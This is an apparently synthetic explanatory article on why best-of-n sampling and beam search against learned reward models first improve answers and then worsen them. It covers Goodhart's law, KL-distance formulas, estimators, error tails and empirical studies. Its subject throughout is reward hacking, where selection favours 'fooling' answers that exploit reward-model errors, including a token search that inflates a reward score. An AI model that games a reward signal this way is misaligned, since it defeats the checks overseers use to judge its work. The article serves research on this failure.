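# Why best-of-n sampling and search against learned reward models improve results and then worsen them

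## Best-of-n, search and the turnover point

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Some papers call this rejection sampling or reranking. Search methods score answers while they are still partly written and drop those that score poorly. Both approaches use extra computation when the model answers a question instead of during training, and the gains can be large. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found that a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and 100 candidate answers to choose from slightly beat a fine-tuned model about thirty times its size that answered once.

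The scoring model is a trained network too, and some of its scores are wrong. Picking the highest-scoring answer tends to favor both good answers and answers whose scores are too high by mistake. The pick is usually a good answer when there are only a handful of candidates, but with hundreds or thousands, scoring mistakes can determine which answer is picked, and the picked answers then get worse even though their scores keep improving. This is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

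### One problem, five answers

GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published with their paper, includes one about two people who split 100 dollars. Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? Brad's share is 20 dollars, so Jeff's is 80. Suppose a language model writes five solutions, here in order from the lowest score to the highest:

| Solution | Final answer | Score | Correct? |
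|---|---|---|---|
| Brad gets 100/4 = 25, so Jeff gets the other 75 | 75 | 0.10 | no |
| Brad gets 25, so Jeff gets 4 × 25 | 100 | 0.30 | no |
| Brad gets x and Jeff 4x; 5x = 100, so x = 20 | 80 | 0.55 | yes |
| Five equal shares of 20, four of them for Jeff | 80 | 0.70 | yes |
| Brad gets 100, so Jeff gets 4 × 100 | 400 | 0.85 | no |

The last solution comes from Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter system, which answered 400 dollars by that reasoning when they ran it on this problem. The rest of the table, including the scores, is made up for illustration.

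The language model that writes the solutions is the *generator*. The model that scores them is the *reward model* (Cobbe and colleagues call theirs a verifier). Its output is called the *proxy score* because it stands in for the answer's *true quality*, which is harder to measure. Here true quality is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Best-of-n with n = 5 returns 400, a *fooling answer*, meaning a wrong answer that scores higher than the correct ones. The pool contains two correct solutions, so the failure is entirely in the choice, and the problem still counts towards *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

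*Weighted voting* would have avoided the mistake. It adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. Here that is 80, with 1.25 against 0.85 for 400. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a supervised fine-tuned model got 41.1% of final answers wrong when it answered once, 22.3% with a plain majority vote, and 14.1% when reward-model scores weighted the vote. Voting needs candidates that can give the same answer, so it suits numerical answers better than essays or chat replies.

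Reward models differ mainly in what their training labels cover. An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether the final answer was right, or from which of two whole responses people preferred. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. (Their verifier outputs a prediction after every token, but the label still comes from the final answer, so it remains an outcome reward model.)

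Chat prompts usually have no final answer to check, so the labels come from people who compare two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual model of such comparisons. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing. A single preference score therefore has no absolute meaning, which makes it harder to plot proxy scores and true quality on the same chart.

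A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. In the fifth solution above, it can mark down "Brad gets 100" separately from the multiplication that follows, which is correct as arithmetic. The step labels can come from human annotators or from more sampling. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, had the generator continue from each step and used the continuations to estimate how likely the step was to lead to a correct answer. Earlier work combined the step scores into one score per solution by taking their product or minimum. Snell and colleagues used the score at the last step, which worked best in their tests.

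*Beam search* uses the step scores while the generator is still writing. In Snell and colleagues' version, with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the generator writes 16 first steps. The reward model scores them, the search keeps the four best, and the generator writes four different second steps for each, which makes 16 partial solutions again. The cycle repeats until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed, and weighted voting then decides among the finished solutions. A variant, lookahead search, extends each partial solution by a few steps before the reward model scores it.

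Best-of-n selects once among complete solutions, while beam search selects among partial solutions at every step, so one wrong score early on can remove every correct solution that would have followed from a sound beginning. Partial solutions are also harder to score. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that typical reward models may fail to account for where an incomplete solution leads.

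### The turnover point, and three curves that resemble it

S(n) is the average proxy score of the answer that best-of-n returns, and Q(n) is that answer's average true quality. S(n) cannot fall as n grows, because the best score among ten candidates is at least as high as the best among the first nine. Q(n) can fall, and if it rises to a peak first, that peak is the *turnover point*. Increasing n past this point causes *over-optimization*, where stronger selection on the proxy score keeps raising that score but lowers true quality. For beam search, the beam width or the total number of generations takes the place of n.

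In a real turnover, true quality rises and then falls as the budget grows. Cobbe and colleagues first reported one on GSM8K, where the fall began beyond 400 candidates per problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a law to the same rise and fall on chat prompts. Papers also report several other disappointing curves that readers easily mistake for a turnover.

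One of these is the curve that levels off, which wastes computation but does no harm. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2-S* to revise its own answers and found that its accuracy from parallel samples on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, seemed to plateau at higher sampling budgets. The simplest explanation is saturation. Once n is so large that the pool for a given problem almost always contains the highest-scoring answer the generator can realistically write, further samples change nothing. But accuracy may be climbing on some problems and falling on others, so a level curve over a whole benchmark does not rule out over-optimization on part of it.

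The proxy score can also rise faster than true quality while both are still rising. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The highest-scoring sample in a large pool tends to have positive noise, so its score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the pool. That sample is still better on average than the winner of a smaller pool. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between proxy and true scores as a sign of how far selection exploits the reward model. That seems right, but the gap can keep widening without true quality ever starting to fall.

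Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that noise alone can cause overestimation. When a judge's scores for the same candidate vary from one reading to the next, reusing the scores that selected the winner can overstate its expected reward. They prove that, with a fixed table of K independent scores per candidate, an estimator that is unbiased in all such cases exists only if the selection rule uses fewer than K scores per candidate.

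Unlike a verifier's estimated probability of correctness, a preference score can't be plotted directly on the same axis as accuracy. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model's scores to average zero on the generator's unselected answers, and rescaled the proxy scores, before comparing them with the true ones.

A method can also lose its lead without getting any worse. In the MATH experiments of Snell and colleagues, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets and often came out below it as the budget grew towards 256 generations. That result compares two methods at equal cost, and it is compatible with both curves still rising. (The same paper contains a real fall too, for beam search on the easier problems. It is a separate finding.)

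These cases call for different remedies. If quality falls, the remedy is to draw fewer samples or change the selection rule. If quality levels off, the only reason to draw fewer samples is to save money. If quality is still improving but the proxy score is rising faster, more samples are still worthwhile, but the score is not a reliable forecast of quality. If another method does better at a given budget, it is the one to use there.

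### How far selection moves the answers

Many papers plot results against *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) instead of the number of samples, which is the natural measure of how hard best-of-n selects. KL distance measures how much the distribution of answers after selection differs from the generator's own distribution. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the answers that selection returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means that selection left the distribution unchanged.

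For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each candidate's score with its percentile u among all the answers the generator might write, so u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 before selection. The KL distance is therefore the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the density of the highest draw, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

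| n | KL distance (nats) | Winner's average percentile by proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

The right-hand column is n/(n + 1), which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives for scores without ties; ties can only lower it. Both columns rise slowly as n grows. Increasing n sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds about four nats.

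OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, concludes that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimization. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator to earn higher proxy scores, had typically reached a KL distance of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same distance. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar change in scores, and they advise against using KL distance to compare one method with another.

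The formula is also not always exact, although many papers present it as exact. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that it is exact when no two answers to a prompt share a score, the number of possible answers is infinite, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. With finitely many possible answers, the formula gives only an upper bound.

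The bound can be very loose. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, consider a generator that is equally likely to give either of two answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the KL distance cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At n = 4 the true distance is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 100 the true distance is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6.

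The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 100, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if δ is under about five in a million. Long solutions, compared word for word, may well meet this condition, but bare final answers do not. If the generator gives 400 as its final answer one time in five, a system that always returns 400 is only log 5, about 1.6 nats, away from the generator's distribution of final answers, however many samples it drew.

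Gao and colleagues computed the KL distances of their best-of-n curves from the formula, so those distances may be too large. The turnover point is still at the same n, because the formula always rises with n and converting n to nats only relabels the axis.

### A whole curve from one pool

The obvious way to measure Q(n) is to draw n answers, check the one with the highest score, and repeat many times for each n of interest. Each measurement uses n answers, and a measurement for n = 100 doesn't help with n = 200. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, describes an estimator that needs far fewer answers. Gao and colleagues later adopted it.

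Draw one pool of N answers and rank them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Now imagine running best-of-n on every possible subset of n answers from the pool. The answer of rank i wins a subset exactly when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, that happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets. So give the answer of rank i the weight

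C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

multiply by its true quality, and add up over the pool. Each subset is a fair trial of best-of-n, and so the average over all subsets is an unbiased estimate of Q(n) for that prompt. One pool serves every n up to N. For a benchmark, one computes the estimate for each problem and averages over the problems.

The five solutions to the problem of Jeff and Brad have true values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in rising order of score. Their weights are:

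| n | 75 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 400 | Q(n) | Average proxy score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

Accuracy in this small pool peaks at n = 2. A correct solution wins five of the ten possible pairs, with the lower-scoring answer of 80 winning two and the higher-scoring one winning three. As n increases further, the fooling answer appears in a larger share of the subsets and wins whenever it appears, so accuracy falls to zero. The proxy score and coverage both rise during this decline, so neither would have revealed it.

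### Why the right-hand end is noisy

The last row of that table depends on one solution. If the generator had written a low-scoring mistake instead of the 400 solution, the estimate at n = 5 would have been 1 rather than 0.

The same thing happens in large pools. The answer with the highest score carries a weight of n/N. In a pool of 1,000, that is 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100, 50% at n = 500 and 100% at n = 1,000. The effective number of independent answers behind each estimate, calculated roughly from the weights, is 2N/n − 1. That is about 200 at n = 10, three at n = 500 and one at n = 1,000.

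Averaging over problems reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Snell and colleagues tested on 500 MATH problems. At an accuracy of about 60%, with one effective reading per problem, the standard error is up to 2.2 percentage points. It is smaller if the problems are held fixed and only the pools vary, because on many problems every pool leads to the same outcome. A dip of a point or two at the largest values of n could easily be chance, though it won't look like it. Neighbouring values of n depend on the same few top-ranked answers, so a chance result in one of those answers appears as a smooth bend in the curve.

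Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied these same weights for estimating the expected best result from n training runs. They simulated pools of 30 and compared three estimators. The unbiased one had the highest variance, and the gap grew with n. They also used each estimator, with n equal to the pool size, to decide which of two text classifiers was better. The unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice more often than the two biased ones.

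Dodge and colleagues recommend an estimator that draws its subsets with replacement, which has a small bias and the lowest overall error. That advice doesn't fully apply to best-of-n. The same answer can be drawn twice, so a draw of five can contain fewer than five different answers and behave like a draw with a smaller n. This slightly underestimates an expected maximum, but when the curve has a turnover, it understates the fall. In the five-solution pool, the estimator gives 0.32 at n = 5, where the unbiased estimate is 0.

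The better remedies require more samples. An experimenter can draw a pool several times larger than the largest n on the chart, or draw several independent pools per problem and show the spread as error bars. Without at least one of these, a dip that appears only at the largest values of n is weak evidence of a turnover.

### What stands in for true quality

So far we have treated true quality as known. In experiments, researchers have to measure it, and they have done so by checking answers, asking human judges or using a "gold" reward model.

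Checking final answers takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, and most work on mathematics relies on it. However, it counts a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) names these false positives as the main weakness of final-answer checking. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 11.4% of the right-answer solutions from a supervised fine-tuned model contained a reasoning mistake. Selecting solutions with a reward model cut that to under 5%, an improvement that final-answer checking could not detect.

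*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with manual marking at different numbers of samples and found a gap between them throughout. A gap of constant size would lower the whole curve without moving its peak, so automatic marking could still locate the turnover point. But on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was much wider for general-purpose models than for mathematical ones, so this may not hold for problems near the limit of what the generator can do. The answer key can also be wrong. After Cobbe and colleagues had repaired or discarded the GSM8K problems on which contractors disagreed, a second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7%.

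Human judges are the natural choice for evaluating chat, where there is usually no answer key, but using them to measure a whole curve is expensive. The curve needs many points, and detecting the small differences between neighbouring values of n takes many comparisons. Human judgments are also noisy, vary from person to person, and can favour the wrong answer, for example when a confident mistake reads better than a careful correct reply. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that even human preferences can fail to measure what matters, but sets the issue aside.

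To avoid collecting human judgements for every answer, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Scoring an answer's quality then took only one more model call, so they could test best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. This setup measures the proxy's errors relative to the gold model but not the gold model's errors relative to people, so a response that exploits a weakness shared by both models will count as an improvement.

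*WebGPT* used a validation reward model, trained on a separate part of the human comparison data, to estimate human preference. The model's scores predicted human preference well for n up to 64. However, the paper predicts that they will overestimate it once n is large enough, because selection will eventually over-optimize the validation model as well. A turnover point measured with a gold or validation reward model may therefore come later than one measured with human judges.

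## Why picking the highest score can lower true quality

Independent, normally distributed noise inflates the winner's score but doesn't make selection harmful. To see how much quality survives, write an answer's score as X + Z, where X is its true quality and Z is the reward model's error, and let both average zero. Among answers with a score of c, the average true quality is then

c × var(X)/(var(X) + var(Z)).

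The fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts X from the score. When the variables are normal, that line gives the exact average of X at each score. The slope is positive however large the error variance is, so higher-scoring answers are better on average across the whole range of scores.

If quality and error both have variance 1, each contributes half of the winner's score on average. The highest-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true quality of 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the quality, the winner among 1,000 scores about 10 and has a true quality of about 1, which is still one standard deviation better than a typical answer.

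*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise and fall of true quality to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the item's value. But in the normal model, the winner's curse occurs at every n above 1 and true quality never falls, so the curse can't be the whole explanation. Something must also go wrong specifically at the highest scores, which can happen if very large errors are too common or if bad answers get larger errors than good ones.

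### How common large errors are

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. To see why this matters, suppose 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 plus noise, and wrong ones score 0 plus noise. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, for three kinds of noise with scale 1.

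| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 64% | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 64% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 64% | 41% |

To score 100, a correct answer needs noise of 99 and a wrong answer needs noise of 100. If the noise is normally distributed, 99 is e^99.5 times as likely as 100, so the score would almost prove that the answer is correct, although nobody would ever see a score that high. Student's t noise is heavy-tailed, which makes 99 and 100 almost equally likely. The score then carries almost no information about correctness, and the chance that the answer is correct drops back towards the generator's own 40%. Laplace noise has an exponential tail, so each extra unit of noise is less likely by the same factor. Correct answers therefore have the same advantage at every score from 1 upwards,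 and accuracy levels off at 64%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these outcomes hold generally when true quality has an upper and a lower limit and the error is independent of it. As n grows, the true quality of best-of-n's pick approaches the best the generator can produce if the error is normal, a plateau if it is Laplace, and the generator's average if it is heavy-tailed. They also prove that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, true quality never falls as n grows, whatever mix of good and bad answers the generator writes.

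*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers the case where true quality has no upper limit. Under its light-tailed theorem, the expected quality of answers that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. The theorem requires that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite average, and that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal error meets this last condition, but Laplace error does not.

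Under the heavy-tailed theorem, the expected quality of answers above the threshold instead returns to the average of all answers. This theorem also assumes independence and a finite average quality. The error's tail must be so heavy that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. Very high quality must also be much rarer than a very large error. Right-or-wrong marking always meets this last condition because quality can't exceed 1.

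Best-of-n works like Kwa and colleagues' threshold rule, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all the answers the generator could write that score higher. The threshold rises as n grows.

If the error is heavy-tailed and some n does better than a single sample, then some finite n must be best, but it may be too large to reach in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 512, using Student's t errors with tails of varying heaviness. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true quality started to fall in every setting they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls. A curve that rises throughout an experiment is therefore only weak evidence that quality will keep rising at larger n.

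Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. The models were a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

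Another search adjusted tokens one by one to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring string it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output. Llama would write that string with a probability of about e^−1340, so best-of-n would not find it at any feasible n.

This is only somewhat reassuring about heavy tails, because Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, not errors, and tested only two models, both small by current standards. The shape of the score distribution also matters less for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function prevents the problem in that kind of reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing function would leave every winner the same. Cobbe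 and colleagues' verifier already outputs a probability, which can't exceed 1, and accuracy still eventually fell as the number of samples grew.

### Errors tied to bad answers

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. Without it, even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful. Suppose again that 40% of answers are correct, and that correct answers score 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Now let the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 1 is correct 60% of the time. An answer that scores 3 is correct 36% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a random answer, and one that scores 5 is correct 1% of the time.

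The correct answers still have the higher average score, but the wrong answers' scores vary more, so nearly all the extreme scores, high and low, belong to wrong answers. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normally distributed errors whose variance depends on true quality. As n grows, the true quality of the highest-scoring answer approaches the quality level with the largest error variance. If that level is below the generator's average quality, best-of-n with a large enough n gives worse answers on average than taking a single sample.

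It seems plausible that reward models are sometimes less accurate on worse answers. A strange answer resembles little in the training data, so the model has less basis for scoring it, and strange answers are probably worse than average. The errors also don't have to be random. A verifier that consistently overrates one type of faulty reasoning will give the top score to any answer that uses it.

Writers on Goodhart's law distinguish several forms, three of which apply here. In the regressional form, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the normally distributed case under this name. In the extremal form, a measure that tracks the goal over the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values. In the adversarial form, someone with other aims exploits the measure.

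| Error | Main premises | True quality as n grows | Form of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed and independent | Large errors are very rare and equally likely for good and bad answers | Keeps rising, or levels off if the tail is exponential | Regressional |
| Heavy-tailed and independent | Large errors are fairly common, and far more common than very high quality | Returns to the generator's average | Regressional in origin, with an extremal effect |
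| Tied to bad answers | Bad answers outnumber good ones among the top scores | Can fall below a single sample | Extremal, or adversarial if something seeks out the errors |

The errors only loosely match the forms. Plain best-of-n is not adversarial, because the generator has no information about how the reward model scores answers and doesn't change in response. It produces answers with mistakenly high scores only by chance. Kwa and colleagues' token search looks for high scores, as does reinforcement learning against a reward model, so both can find errors that sampling would miss.

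### A worked example with three kinds of answer

A simple model can produce both the rise and the fall. In it, a share p of the generator's answers are correct, a share e are fooling answers, and the rest are plainly wrong. The reward model ranks all fooling answers above all correct ones, and all correct answers above all plainly wrong ones.

Best-of-n then succeeds when the n candidates include no fooling answer and at least one correct one. The chance of no fooling answer is (1 − e)^n. From this we subtract the chance that all n candidates are plainly wrong, which gives

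accuracy = (1 − e)^n − (1 − e − p)^n.

With p = 0.4 and e = 0.001, so that one answer in a thousand is fooling, the results are:

| n | Coverage | Chance that the pool contains a fooling answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.4% | 87% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 12. From n = 916 onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single sample, and accuracy eventually goes to zero. The early gains come quickly because each extra sample removes about 40% of the remaining risk that the pool has no correct answer. By n = 12 that risk is only about 0.2%, so more samples can add almost no further gain, but each one still raises the risk of a fooling answer by about 0.1 percentage points.

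Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the location of the peak:

n = log[log(1 − e − p)/log(1 − e)] / log[(1 − e)/(1 − e − p)],

which is 12.2 here. The rate of fooling answers enters through a logarithm of a logarithm, so it has surprisingly little effect on the peak. If fooling answers are ten times rarer, at one in 10,000, the peak moves only from 12 to 17. The fall, however, becomes ten times slower. Accuracy drops to 67% at n = 4,000 instead of 400. A better reward model may therefore barely change the best n while making it much less costly to overshoot.

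The example assumes that every problem has the same share of fooling answers, and this assumption has a large effect. Suppose instead that 1% of problems have a fooling share of 10% and the others have none. The average share is still one in a thousand, but accuracy at n = 1,000 is now 99%, because the fooling answers can ruin only the few problems where they occur. The average rate of fooling answers is therefore not enough to predict the curve over a benchmark. (The share of correct answers matters too, and the same formula gives a very different curve on hard problems, where p is small.)

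### When the curve has a single peak

The three-class curve has one peak, and many discussions of over-optimization take it for granted that real curves do as well. The score percentiles from the derivation of the KL formula give a way to test this. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u, and call it the *rank curve*. The winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), so

Q(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

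with the integral running from 0 to 1. The generator and the reward model affect the result only through r. In the three-class example, r is 0 over the bottom 59.9% of answers, 1 over the next 40% and 0 over the top 0.1%.

The June 2025 version of Khalaf and colleagues' "inevitability of reward hacking" theorem places two conditions on the selection method. First, the ratio of the density under strong selection to the density under weak selection must rise with the score, so that stronger selection consistently shifts probability towards higher scores. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to selection strength must also rise with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions because its derivative, 1/n + log u, rises with the score. Khalaf and colleagues claim that, under these conditions, Q(n) either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point for any bounded and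 non-negative true quality.

That leaves four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The theorem's name is a little misleading because steady improvement is one of them. If r is smooth near its ends, its slopes there determine which shape occurs. A rise followed by a fall requires r to increase at the lowest scores and decrease at the highest.

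The claim is too broad as stated, however. Suppose a reward model puts correct answers in two separate bands. Answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, those between the 90th and the 99.9th are wrong, those in the top 0.1% are correct again, and the bottom half are all wrong. True quality is bounded and non-negative, as the theorem requires, and

Q(n) = 1 − 0.999^n + 0.9^n − 0.5^n.

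This rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to about 5% near n = 45, and climbs back to 63% by n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof wrongly applies a standard result about averaging to the product of r(u) and (1/n + log u). The result holds for a fixed function, but this product changes with n.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the rank curve rises to a single peak and then falls, or moves in only one direction, Q(n) does the same. If the rank curve strictly decreases over some interval ending at the top rank, Q(n) peaks at a finite n. More generally, Q(n) can have fewer turning points than the rank curve, but not more.

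The proof for a single peak starts with the effect of drawing one more sample, which changes the result only if the new answer beats the current winner. If r has a small step up or down at percentile u, the new sample moves the result past that step when the first n answers all lie below u and the new one lies above it. This has probability u^n(1 − u), so Q(n + 1) − Q(n) is the sum of all the steps in r, each multiplied by u^n(1 − u) for the percentile u where it occurs.

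If r peaks at percentile u*, we can divide everything by (u*)^n without changing the sign. Each step's weight is then (u/u*)^n(1 − u). This never grows with n for the upward steps, which all lie at or below u*, but it does grow for the downward steps, which lie above u*. So once the downward steps outweigh the upward ones, they do so for every larger n, and no further sample helps.

The three-class example has one upward step at 0.599 and one downward step at 0.999, so the gain from adding one more sample to n is 0.401 × 0.599^n − 0.001 × 0.999^n. The gain is positive up to n = 11 and negative from n = 12, so the peak is at n = 12, which agrees with the formula.

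The condition may hold on every problem in a benchmark and still fail for the benchmark as a whole. If the rank curves peak early for easy problems and late for hard ones, their average can have several peaks. This matters for HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n, which relies on a single peak.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested how small a part of the proxy score's range has to be wrong for true quality to fall. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. True quality rose and then fell even when the reversed part was only the top 5%. They built the reversal in by hand, so the test doesn't show how often trained reward models have one.

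### What average accuracy misses

Developers commonly evaluate a reward model on held-out pairs of answers by counting how often it scores the better answer higher. In the three-class example, the reward model ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one only if the incorrect answer is fooling. One in 600 incorrect answers is fooling, so the model's accuracy on such pairs is 99.8%, and a test with 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than two fooling answers on average. Yet best-of-n with this reward model is right only 37% of the time at n = 1,000.

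A different reward model can have the same pairwise accuracy without making best-of-n results worse as n grows. Suppose it never overrates a wrong answer but puts one correct answer in 600 at the very bottom of its ranking. It also orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n accuracy climbs towards 100% and stays there, because ranking a correct answer last makes almost no difference when there are other correct answers to choose from.

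Pairwise accuracy weights mistakes by how often they occur in random pairs. Only about 2% of random pairs contain an answer from the top 1% of scores, but best-of-n with n = 100 returns such an answer 63% of the time. The mistakes that determine the result of best-of-n therefore have very little effect on pairwise accuracy, and an improvement in accuracy may come entirely from answers that best-of-n would never return.

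Testing best-of-n at small n can't rule out a defect that matters only at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same rank curve except in the top share δ of answers, their accuracies at a given n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. For a defect in the top 0.1%, this bound is 1 percentage point at n = 10 and 63 points at n = 1,000.

The argument above shows that picking the highest score can lower quality, and tests of real reward models have found that it does in some cases. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt from four generators. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy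 peaked at n = 2 and then fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, dropping between n = 1 and n = 32 by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

The study then compared ways of predicting where a limit on n would help. It split the data for each combination in two, chose a limit on one half and checked it on the other, which gave 130 trials. The limit clearly helped in nine. A measure based on the correctness of the top four responses separated those nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without checking any answers, did worse than guessing at 0.355. This is another reason not to treat light-tailed scores alone as reassuring.

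So low average accuracy is a useful warning in practice, at least for failures that appear within 32 samples. There is much less evidence that high average accuracy implies safety at large n. In this study, the "top" was the best-scoring eighth of the responses, which is broad enough for average accuracy to reflect. A pool of 32 has only about a 3% chance of containing even one answer from the top 0.1%.

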